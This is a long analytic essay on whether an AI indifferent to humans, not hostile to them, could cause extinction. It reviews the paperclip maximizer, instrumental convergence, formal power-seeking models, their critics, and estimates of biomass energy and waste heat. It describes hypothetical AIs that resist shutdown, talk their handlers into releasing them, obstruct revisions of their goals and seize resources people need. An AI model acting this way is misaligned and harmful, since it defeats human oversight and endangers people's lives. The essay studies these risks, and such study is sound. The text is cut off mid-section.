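# Indifference Rather Than Hostility as Sufficient for AI-Caused Extinction

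## The claim and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a powerful enough AI could cause human extinction without wishing anyone harm. It would pursue a goal that has nothing to do with people, using up land, energy and materials they depend on, and they would be unable to stop it. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much the same way in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, because it could do only one thing, and large corporations, because they are too loosely organized to count as a single intellect.

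Strictly, the claim is that human extinction follows if a superintelligence meets four conditions together. Indifference alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator is indifferent to human survival and is harmless.

1. Its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, give human survival no weight.
2. More resources or more security always help those goals.
3. It can override human resistance.
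4. It has no sufficient instrumental reason to keep humans alive. (An instrumental reason is one that serves the AI's other ends.)

"Indifference is sufficient for extinction" is therefore shorthand for the claim that, once conditions 2 to 4 hold, extinction follows without hostility.

Critics of the argument dispute different conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, report several of these objections in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The physicist Frank Tipler disputes condition 2 because he thinks resources are so abundant that a powerful agent would leave humanity alone. J. Storrs Hall expects powerful AIs to behave ethically because trade pays, which in effect denies condition 4. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts conditions 1 and 3 because he sees no reason to expect that AIs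 will work against human values and get around the safeguards people set. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer with a mathematical model in which an agent does trade and cooperate, but only while this gains it more than taking the resources by force or other means.

### Hostility, indifference and care

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns. Few people want to fill one out, but most do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do want. An AI could likewise protect itself, gather energy or flatter its operators without valuing any of these for its own sake.

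An AI's possible attitudes toward humans differ in what its final goals contain. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden compares a superintelligence to people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway. To extend his comparison, suppose three road builders each find an anthill on their route. The first hates ants and would poison the nest even if it were a mile from the road. The second has nothing against ants. He bulldozes the nest because it is in the way, and would leave it alone if it were well to one side. The third rather likes ants and would move the nest if that took ten minutes, but not if it took ten weeks.

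Hostility means wanting harm for its own sake, and malice and hatred mean the same thing here. Indifference means giving human survival no weight in one's final goals. An indifferent AI might still study humans closely, bargain with them or guard against them for instrumental reasons. Slight care means giving human survival a positive but very small weight. Whether an AI with slight care spares humans depends on the cost of sparing, which is the share of its attainable resources that it gives up by keeping them alive.

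Two more terms describe how an indifferent agent can kill. A side effect is a result the agent neither seeks nor needs as a means, such as the builder's crushing of the nest. Pre-emption, for an AI, means killing humans because of what they might otherwise do to it or its plans. The builder would be acting pre-emptively if the ants were a kind that tunnels under roadbeds and he wiped them out before laying the asphalt. That killing would be deliberate but not hostile, since he would lose all interest in the ants if they stopped tunnelling.

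A little arithmetic ties the terms to the four conditions. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent by its utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. Let the number be 1 when an AI puts every attainable resource to use for its main goal, and let it fall in step with any resources the AI gives up. Keeping humans alive then costs *c*, the cost of sparing. Living humans may also be useful to the AI, or dangerous to it; call that instrumental value *b*, which is negative when the danger outweighs the use. Finally, let *w* be the weight that the AI puts on human survival for its own sake. The AI spares humanity when

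*w* + *b* > *c*.

Hostility is a negative *w*, indifference is *w* = 0, and slight care is a small positive *w*. Condition 1 sets *w* to zero, condition 2 makes *c* greater than zero, condition 4 keeps *b* below *c*, and condition 3 means that humans cannot change the outcome by making themselves too hard to remove. The sum leaves a good deal out (few real goals improve in exact proportion to resources), but it shows that when *w* is zero and humans have no use, any positive *c*, however small, is enough to decide against sparing them. If *w* is small but positive and humans still have no use, the outcome depends on whether *c* is smaller than *w*.

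### The paperclip maximizer

The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom introduced it in his 2003 paper, in which well-meaning programmers create the AI by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The AI turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

All four conditions appear in the story. The AI's goal is measured only in paperclips, so people's survival adds nothing to it. "As many as possible" has no upper limit, so another tonne of steel or another power station always helps. As for resistance, Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival. It could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. Even if its makers confined it to an isolated computer with a text interface, it might talk its handlers into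 letting it out. The last condition holds if machines the AI designs work better than people do and if people have nothing to sell that it could not take.

Bostrom returned to that last point in 2012 with the example of an AI whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Its makers might arrange for promoting human welfare to be its best way of getting more decimals. But once the AI expects more decimals from destroying the human species than from cooperating, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn." The AI would have no feelings about people before or after this change.

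A worthy goal can fail in the same way as the deliberately pointless goal of making paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a highly capable AI instructed to cure cancer, which might kidnap people as test subjects or spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. People would benefit from a cure, but the instruction to find one doesn't include keeping them alive to use it.

Bostrom doubts that ordering 32 paperclips instead of "as many as possible" would solve the problem if the AI maximizes expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. After making the 32 clips, such an AI could still not be quite certain that all of them met the specification, so it could keep testing them and gathering more resources to run the tests. Each round would add less than the one before, but the AI would continue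 as long as no other action scored higher. Bostrom states openly that he is assuming the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. He also makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily and for latecomers whose rivals already hold everything within reach. Condition 2 therefore covers many goals that look modest, but not every goal in every situation.

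### How the argument developed

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. In all the later versions of this thought experiment, too, the task has no harmful aim, the machine does it well, and people lose the Earth as a result.

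Bostrom's 2003 paper made the point as part of a wider warning against attributing human motives to machines. Stephen Omohundro (2007) generalized it in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that AI systems with harmless goals will not be harmless unless people design them with great care. The version he published the following year (Omohundro 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety." Omohundro called such tendencies drives. Bostrom later objected that the word suggests urges like those people feel, whereas the argument needs only an agent that works out what would be useful. He called the idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few instrumental ones, such as staying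 in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of MIRI, gave the argument its best-known wording when he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

By 2016 writers usually presented the risk by contrasting indifference with malice. Eden, writing for the Sapience Project, a think tank, formally concluded that the risks of AI arise from indifference and not from malevolence. He reported that nearly all informed accounts reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films, on the grounds that a machine has no reason to develop hatred unprompted. As evidence that indifference can be lethal, he cites how humans treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to.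 These cases show that a stronger species can ruin a weaker one without malice. They are less useful for judging how often this will happen, since humans also keep pets and nature reserves. Eden also uses "indifference" more broadly than the definition above allows, applying it to a well-meaning AI that doesn't know what people value and decides to put everyone under hallucinogenic drugs. Such an AI cares about people, so its *w* is above zero and it does not meet condition 1.

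Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a mass audience in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, applies to any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques." This goes well beyond the conditional claim because it asserts that an AI built by such methods would meet the conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the danger Yudkowsky has warned of for decades as an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with." *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of the book, finds that its case still depends on open questions.

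### Why condition 1 needs an argument of its own

In the paperclip story, the AI is assumed to give people no weight. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people most often cite as evidence that a real superintelligence would be like this, does not settle the question. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom admits small exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

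The thesis is a response to the common reassurance that a mind far wiser than any human would also be kinder. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that nobody can fully understand without being moved to act on them, an AI could be superb at planning and lack the faculty for grasping those facts. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without some desire would also support the thesis, but Bostrom does not need it. It is enough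 that an agent can have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

This defence seems good because it limits the thesis to the claim that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, without giving a probability. Bostrom writes in a footnote that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but it does not follow that designers would find it easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book, similarly notes that Bostrom supposes an AI "could be" programmed with final goals that stay fixed and overwhelm everything else, which is weaker than saying that AIs will have such goals.

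Bostrom also makes a claim about likelihood, that an AI that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if a designer has to write the goal down, since pi has a short definition and nobody has a good definition of welfare. But developers train today's language models on human writing and human feedback instead of writing down their goals, so how easily a goal can be stated is poor evidence about which goals a system will acquire.

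The thesis commits people to very little, as the economist Bryan Caplan's (2016) reply to Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky had listed the premises of his case and asked Caplan which ones he denied. The first included the statement that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan could agree with this and remain sceptical, because the statement is true whether developers make nearly every AI nice through hard work or never manage to.

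Soares limits his own argument in the same way. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he says that if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." This claim is conditional, and in written exchanges Soares has acknowledged that it cannot by itself show that people will probably die. That would take a further argument that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all. He believes that such an argument exists and that making an AI care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values, but his critics dispute this.

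Evidence that AIs will have the wrong goals does not establish that they will be indifferent to people. Rose Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divided the broader case for AI catastrophe into separate premises, including that some capable systems will be misaligned and that some of those systems will seek power. Misaligned here means that their goals will conflict with human goals. She judged the evidence at the time "concerning but inconclusive." Misalignment is a wider category than indifference. A misaligned AI might hate people, be indifferent to them or be slightly fond of them, and a slightly fond AI may let them live if sparing them interferes little enough with its other goals.

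## What optimization does to things the goal leaves out

An AI that gives human survival no weight might still do people no harm, because it could stay away from places that don't interest it. Tipler's expectation that powerful machines will leave humanity alone depends on something like this. In two mathematical models, whatever the goal leaves out ends up worse off, but each model needs assumptions that some goals would not satisfy.

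### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe with a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include technology, for example, because a machine can make new actions possible.

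The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the state in which region *i* ends up. Only final states count, so delay in itself costs the agent nothing. Among all the strategies that its resources allow, the agent follows one with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is constant, meaning the region adds the same amount to the sum whatever happens there. The agent's only reason to act in such a region is to get resources to use elsewhere.

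The proofs use two more concepts. A null action is one that brings in no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at least one step produces new resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to building solar panels, which use energy at first and return it later, but their formal definition is stricter because it doesn't allow a loss at any step. They call the series a free lunch if it needs no resources to start.

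Suppose a workable strategy takes only null actions in region *i*, and that region has a cheap lunch that uses only resources the strategy does not need elsewhere. By Lemma 1, an agent indifferent to the region can add the cheap lunch and do exactly as well as before. The cheap lunch never shrinks the resource pool, so the rest of the plan goes ahead unchanged and the other regions end in the same states. Region *i* contributes the same constant either way. Theorem 1 follows, which says that if an optimal strategy omits such a cheap lunch, another optimal strategy includes it.

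Theorem 2 covers the case where the agent not only may take the resources but must. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without drawing anything from region *i*. Suppose some plan for those regions would beat *u*, and a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply the resources for it. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*, because a strategy that takes nothing from there can never score more than *u* plus the constant. Theorem 3 extends this conclusion to an agent that cares somewhat about region *i*, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst possible states.

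These theorems don't prove that an AI would harm anyone. A non-null action is any action that brings in something new, so an AI that put one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy Theorem 2 without hurting anyone. The agent would go on to take everything only if it kept finding uses for what it took.

The worked example has an agent of that kind. In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes one unit of energy. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

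In a small example, region A reads 0000, region H reads 0110, and the agent gives H a weight of zero. If the agent leaves H alone, it can score at most 2, by burning two of A's bits and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns all four bits in H, it can turn A into 1111 and score 4, leaving H as XXXX. A 0 burns as well as a 1, so H's original pattern doesn't affect what happens to it.

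Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in H or all but one. This is because any strategy that leaves two bits in H unburned could be improved. If a 0 remains outside H, the agent could have burned one of the two bits and flipped that 0. If no 0 remains outside H, the agent must have burned a bit there to power its flips. It would have done better to spare that bit, burn one of the two in H instead, and use the other to make sure the spared bit was a 1.

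Giving H a positive weight does not make it safe, because the agent then values 1s there, and any optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in the region. If the inhabitants of H depend on the pattern 0110, an agent that values the region highly will rewrite it as 1111 when it has the energy, and an agent that values it slightly will burn it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the same applies to people because human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match whatever the agent values.

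This second case fits the paperclip maximizer better than the first. Paperclips on Earth count as much as paperclips anywhere else, so the maximizer is not indifferent to Earth in the model's sense. Its goal favors a particular state of Earth but gives no weight to human survival, which is only one feature of that state.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's simplifications. Its agent always finds the best strategy, which comes close to omniscience, and they accept that the model may therefore reveal little about which plans a more limited system would discover. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on. Taking things from people who fight back can be dangerous, but this agent faces no such risk unless the modeller deliberately adds it.

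### Attributes missing from the goal

A designer may also leave something out of a goal by oversight, or because it is too hard to specify. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. A human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot receives a substitute goal, or proxy, that includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them count against a shared limit on what is feasible, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The robot keeps changing the world in feasible steps, and the proxy either approaches its highest feasible value or rises without end.

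Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free up room under the limit, and the robot could use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. The proxy would go up, so the process had not settled.

In the simplest case, an AI divides 100 units of land, energy and material between its output *x* and human habitat *h*, so that *x* + *h* = 100. Its utility equals *x*. Say it starts with *x* = 40 and *h* = 60, and people need 20 units of habitat to survive. Every unit it moves from *h* to *x* raises its utility by 1, so it moves all 60, and *h* falls to zero. People start to die when *h* drops from 20 to 19, but that step raises the AI's utility from 80 to 81, the same gain as any other step.

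Destroying habitat is not part of this goal. Suppose 30 units of the habitat are somewhere the AI can't use them. The indifferent AI takes the other 30 and stops, so people survive on what remains. A hostile AI would use some of its own output to destroy the remaining habitat too.

An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. If some physical barrier kept *h* from going below 50, the people in the example would be crowded but alive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an attribute at its floor may not even be suboptimal. Their Theorem 2 identifies when full optimization is sure to be bad. Its condition is that, for every level of human utility *u*, however low, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The condition holds exactly when,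 for every *u*, every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every attribute the proxy leaves out, there is a floor low enough for optimization to bring human utility down to *u* or less. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings people less and less benefit for the room it takes up.

The extinction argument doesn't need most of Theorem 2. It requires only that Theorem 1 hold and that habitat can fall below the level people need, which it can, since a planet can become completely uninhabitable. Theorem 1 in turn assumes that the proxy keeps rising with output, that every bit of habitat the AI keeps reduces the output it can achieve, and that the AI optimizes the proxy fully.

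Early results can be misleading in this model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the system continues to divert attention from the attributes the proxy omits.

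They also examine two remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the human, but it is hard to hold many unlisted things constant. The other remedy is for the human to revise the goal at regular intervals, naming the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct their revisions. A superintelligence that meets condition 3 can obstruct them, and one that maximizes *x* would have a reason to, since a revised goal would probably leave it with less *x*.

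### Goals that run out and resources that cost too much

The AI in the two-good example always wants more *x*. Suppose instead that it wants only 50 units and gains nothing from more. It takes ten units from habitat to go from 40 to 50. After that, it neither gains nor loses by taking any of the remaining 50 units from people, much as in Lemma 1. This does not protect people, because even a small use for more resources would give the AI a reason to take them. Even a small drawback to taking more, however, would be a reason to stop at 50.

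Uncertainty gives an AI with a bounded goal a small use for extra resources. Bostrom's AI with an order for 32 paperclips kept gathering resources to check its work, but such a motive can be very weak. Suppose an AI starts with nothing and wants one working copy of some machine. Each unit of *x* holds one copy, and each copy has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, so the probability that at least one of *x* copies works is 1 − 0.1ˣ. Three copies give 99.9 percent, and the fifth adds less than one hundredth of one percent. If taking units has no downside, a maximizer still takes all hundred, since each one adds something. But if taking each unit is as bad for it as a 0.0001 drop in the probability of success, it stops after four and leaves 96 units of habitat. (A small positive weight on habitat would have the same effect.) Condition 2, that more resources always help, can be strictly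 true for a bounded goal like this one and matter very little in practice.

An agent might also "satisfice", carrying out any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested it in 1956. Suppose the threshold is *x* = 50. An AI that makes the smallest change that passes will stop with *h* at 50, and people survive. An AI that picks at random among all passing divisions, from *x* = 50 to *x* = 100, leaves people their 20 units only 60 percent of the time. Even with the same threshold, what happens to people depends on how the AI searches for a plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worry that a satisficing agent might build a powerful maximizer and hand it the job, since that is a very reliable way to pass a threshold. They regard limited optimization as a promising line of research but not yet a solution.

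The third possibility is that taking resources uses up more than it yields. Let the AI's utility again be *x* without limit, starting from 40 and 60. If each unit of habitat yields 1 and converting it uses up 1.2, the AI takes none. If converting the *n*th unit instead uses up *n*/50, the AI continues until the fiftieth unit, where conversion uses up as much as it yields. That leaves ten units, but people need twenty, so they survive only if conversion stops being worthwhile earlier.

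In the regions model, the theorems do not apply to a region where every action uses more resources than it yields, because such a region contains no cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that Earth is such a region. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, which is roughly ten days of sunlight. They also reject the argument that an agent would leave Earth alone because there is far more energy elsewhere, since an agent that can gain from both the asteroids and the Earth takes both. This answers Tipler's point about abundance, provided the agent has no better use for the time and equipment needed to strip the Earth.

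Gallow's strongest challenge in *Instrumental Convergence?* is to that proviso. Something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their aims, but most sensibly do not try to become one because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia does not need anyone's atoms, and stopping to collect them would delay the milk. A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so calling the downside small already assumes something about the agent's desires.

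This objection does apply to the indifference claim. Sia gives people no weight and harms nobody, because condition 2 is false for a goal like hers. The regions model cannot represent her, because only the final states matter in it, so getting the milk late is as good as getting it promptly. Gallow's objection is much weaker for an AI that wants as much output as possible over an unlimited future, because later output makes up for a pause to gather resources. The indifference claim therefore depends on whether the AIs that people build will have open-ended goals or errands like Sia's.

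### Disputes over power-seeking theorems

Other criticisms concern the broader thesis that almost any superintelligence would seek power, whatever its goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three versions of this thesis. The weakest is that power would help with many goals, and a stronger one is that many agents would pursue it. The version that matters for catastrophe is that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. He argues that the theorems give this last version little support.

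Thorstad, discussing the regions model, finds it plausible but hardly new that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, which is the step the indifference claim needs. He compares this to his own lack of concern for coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. But he objects that the argument from power-seeking was supposed to cover agents that do care about people. For those agents, he says, the model adds little to old philosophical debates about when one may sacrifice some people's interests for others', and philosophers have many proposals for ruling out the worst sacrifices. For example, a designer might put an upper bound on the AI's utility or make it averse to risk. The AI could also estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore the action if that probability was too low.

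If the last of these suggestions worked, it would give people's survival a decisive role in the AI's choices, so it bears on condition 1 and not on the step from indifference to harm. A bounded utility, by contrast, can save people even when the AI gives them no weight, as the example of the machine copies shows, but only if something else weighs against taking more.

Thorstad also observes that somebody has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. But in the example, an agent that values region H fills it with 1s, which destroys the pattern its inhabitants need. This answers the objection only if what the AI values in a region differs from what people value there. Thorstad is right that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert this difference without any support from their theorems. They are right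 that a valued region could still be unsafe, but their model doesn't show how likely that is.

He makes a similar point about morality. The agents in these theorems have little moral understanding or motivation. Present systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who claims a superintelligence would be as deficient as those agents needs to argue for it. This challenges condition 1, and it cannot be answered with a theorem about indifferent agents.

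The other theorem Thorstad examines is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and show that most shuffles favour moves that keep more states within reach. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting shows that most shuffles favour going there. Either a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states was always a poor guide, or it would not, and designers have a simple safeguard. The indifference claim is unaffected either way,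 because it concerns what an agent does if its goals leave people out and does not depend on counting possible goals.

Gallow's formal results also concern possible goals. Suppose Sia's desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even when one would bring her resources. Some tendencies do appear, at least when her desires follow a bell curve. She leans toward acts that leave less to chance and, if she can commit herself to a plan, toward paths that offer more choices later. In many simple cases she also keeps her present desires. Gallow finds no comparable tendency toward surviving, improving herself or acquiring resources. Improving her own mind might even leave more to chance, since she could not be sure what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

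These results count against the idea that doom is the default for a superintelligence with arbitrary desires. They are less relevant to an indifferent superintelligence, because randomly drawn desires almost never produce one. If Sia's desires are drawn from a bell curve, the probability that she values a future with people exactly as much as an otherwise identical future without them is zero. Half the time she would prefer the future with people. The paperclip maximizer example instead involves an AI that cares about one or two things and gives everything else a weight of exactly zero.

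Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* attacks the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline does. Sharadin shows that the obvious baseline, doing nothing, fails. If a job applicant will get the post only by not following up on the application, doing nothing promotes the goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. He prefers to compare one particular action with another. He concludes that neither the probability account nor its main rival in the philosophical literature supports the premise.

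The two-good example already includes this comparison, since taking a unit of habitat gives the AI one more unit of output than leaving it, and output is its only goal. Sharadin's objection therefore applies to the phrase "almost any goal" and not to an AI already known to maximize *x*. He adds that even if there are convergent reasons to gather resources, they are probably very weak. But a weak reason is enough for an AI that gives people no weight and loses nothing by taking their land, because nothing weighs against it. An AI that loses even a little with each unit it takes may well stop early, like the AI with four copies of its machine.

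Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about, and he too assumes ignorance about its goals. If one position offers everything another does and more, a maximizer with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the maximizer is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney and Gallow disagree in large part because they define outcomes differently. In the decisions Gallow thinks most realistic, an outcome includes the choice that led to it, so one option can never contain all the outcomes of another. Tarsney admits that one real option rarely offers everything another does, since most choices open some possibilities and close others.

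He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do, because which position gives more power depends on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent. In an example with four possible outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent in position B can raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An AI that is content with every outcome but one prefers A, which guarantees it a good result, whereas B gives it a five in six chance. An AI that wants only one of the outcomes prefers B, where its chance is one half instead of one third.

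The difficulty shrinks as power approaches the absolute. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty could achieve almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most maximizers to find such power tempting unless they are already doing very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He thinks convergence may be of little use for prediction in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for anything close to that power. Condition 3, under which the AI can override human resistance, is much closer to the first situation. His result supports the indifference claim there, though an AI with a modest goal that it has nearly fulfilled would still fall under his exception.

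One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He describes a group of friends so deferential that any one of them could choose the pizza toppings for everyone, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He suspects that agents compete for power once they want different outcomes and will not give way. An AI that wants output and people who want habitat are in that position whenever both depend on the same land.

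## Extinction through resource use and side effects

People need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An AI with an open-ended goal could deprive them of these without targeting them. It could take the matter, energy and land that people are made of or live on, or it could run so much industry that the by-products made the Earth uninhabitable. There are rough estimates of the energy stored in living things, which affects how much the AI would gain by taking these resources, and of how much heat the planet can shed, which affects how soon the industry would become deadly.

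### Taking what people are made of or live on

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could burn forests and crops for energy to think faster, finish its designs earlier or send out faster space probes. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted to fill space with its projects would gain from starting even slightly earlier.

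Burning every living thing on Earth would release only about as much energy as the Sun emits in sixty millionths of a second. Soares answers, as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that an AI can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, so an indifferent AI would take the biosphere if it gained more resources than it used in doing so.

That paper also put the energy stored in living matter at roughly ten days of sunlight. Soares repeats the figure from memory and warns that he has not redone the calculation for years. *The biomass distribution on Earth*, a census by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), provides data for checking it. It estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which 470 billion are on land and 6 billion in the sea. Most of the rest is in microbes deep underground. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases nearly 20 million joules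 per kilogram when it burns, so it holds roughly 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon. Sunlight at ground level averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, or 16 million joules a day.

Living things on land hold an average of 3.2 kilograms of carbon per square metre, or about 127 million joules, which equals eight days of sunlight. The average for the whole Earth is just under three days. Soares's figure is therefore about right for land but three or four times too high for the planet. His argument survives the difference because it requires only that harvesting yield more energy than it uses. On an average square metre of land, the AI would have to burn more than three litres of diesel to lose energy by harvesting. Living things in a square metre of ocean hold only about an hour's sunlight, equal to roughly a tablespoon of diesel, and in most places they are spread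 through kilometres of water. An AI that harvested only where it gained energy might well leave the plankton alone.

The check also shows that burning biomass would supply little energy compared with solar power. Within weeks, a solar panel would collect more energy from a patch of ground than burning the trees on it could supply. (Most of this fuel would be wood, since stems and trunks make up about 70 percent of plant biomass.) An AI planning more than a month ahead would therefore want the forest mainly for the land under it.

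Human bodies are made of atoms an AI could use, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, but they would be a minor resource. All the people on Earth contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would meet the world's current energy needs for about a day and a half. Crops contain roughly 10 billion tonnes, and they grow on the kind of flat, sunny, accessible land that a builder of solar farms would choose first. If an indifferent AI killed people by taking resources, most of them would probably die of hunger.

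Soares adds that the AI could cause extinction without touching the biosphere. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a gap for the Earth would lose the AI less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, but he argues that an AI with no interest in the Earth would not give up even that.

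### Making the Earth uninhabitable

Yudkowsky also describes a route to extinction in which the AI wants nothing that people have. On the podcast Hard Fork in 2025, he said that if AI-driven fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" (quoted in *Forget woke chatbots*, a news report on the interview). The story in his book with Soares ends similarly. According to *Book review*, a post on the site I'd Rather Be Writing, fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans, used as coolant, boil away.

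Practically all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. Extra heat therefore warms the planet until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the size of the warming:

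Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1].

Here *T*₀ is the temperature without the extra heat, *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *F* is the sunlight the planet absorbs per square metre.

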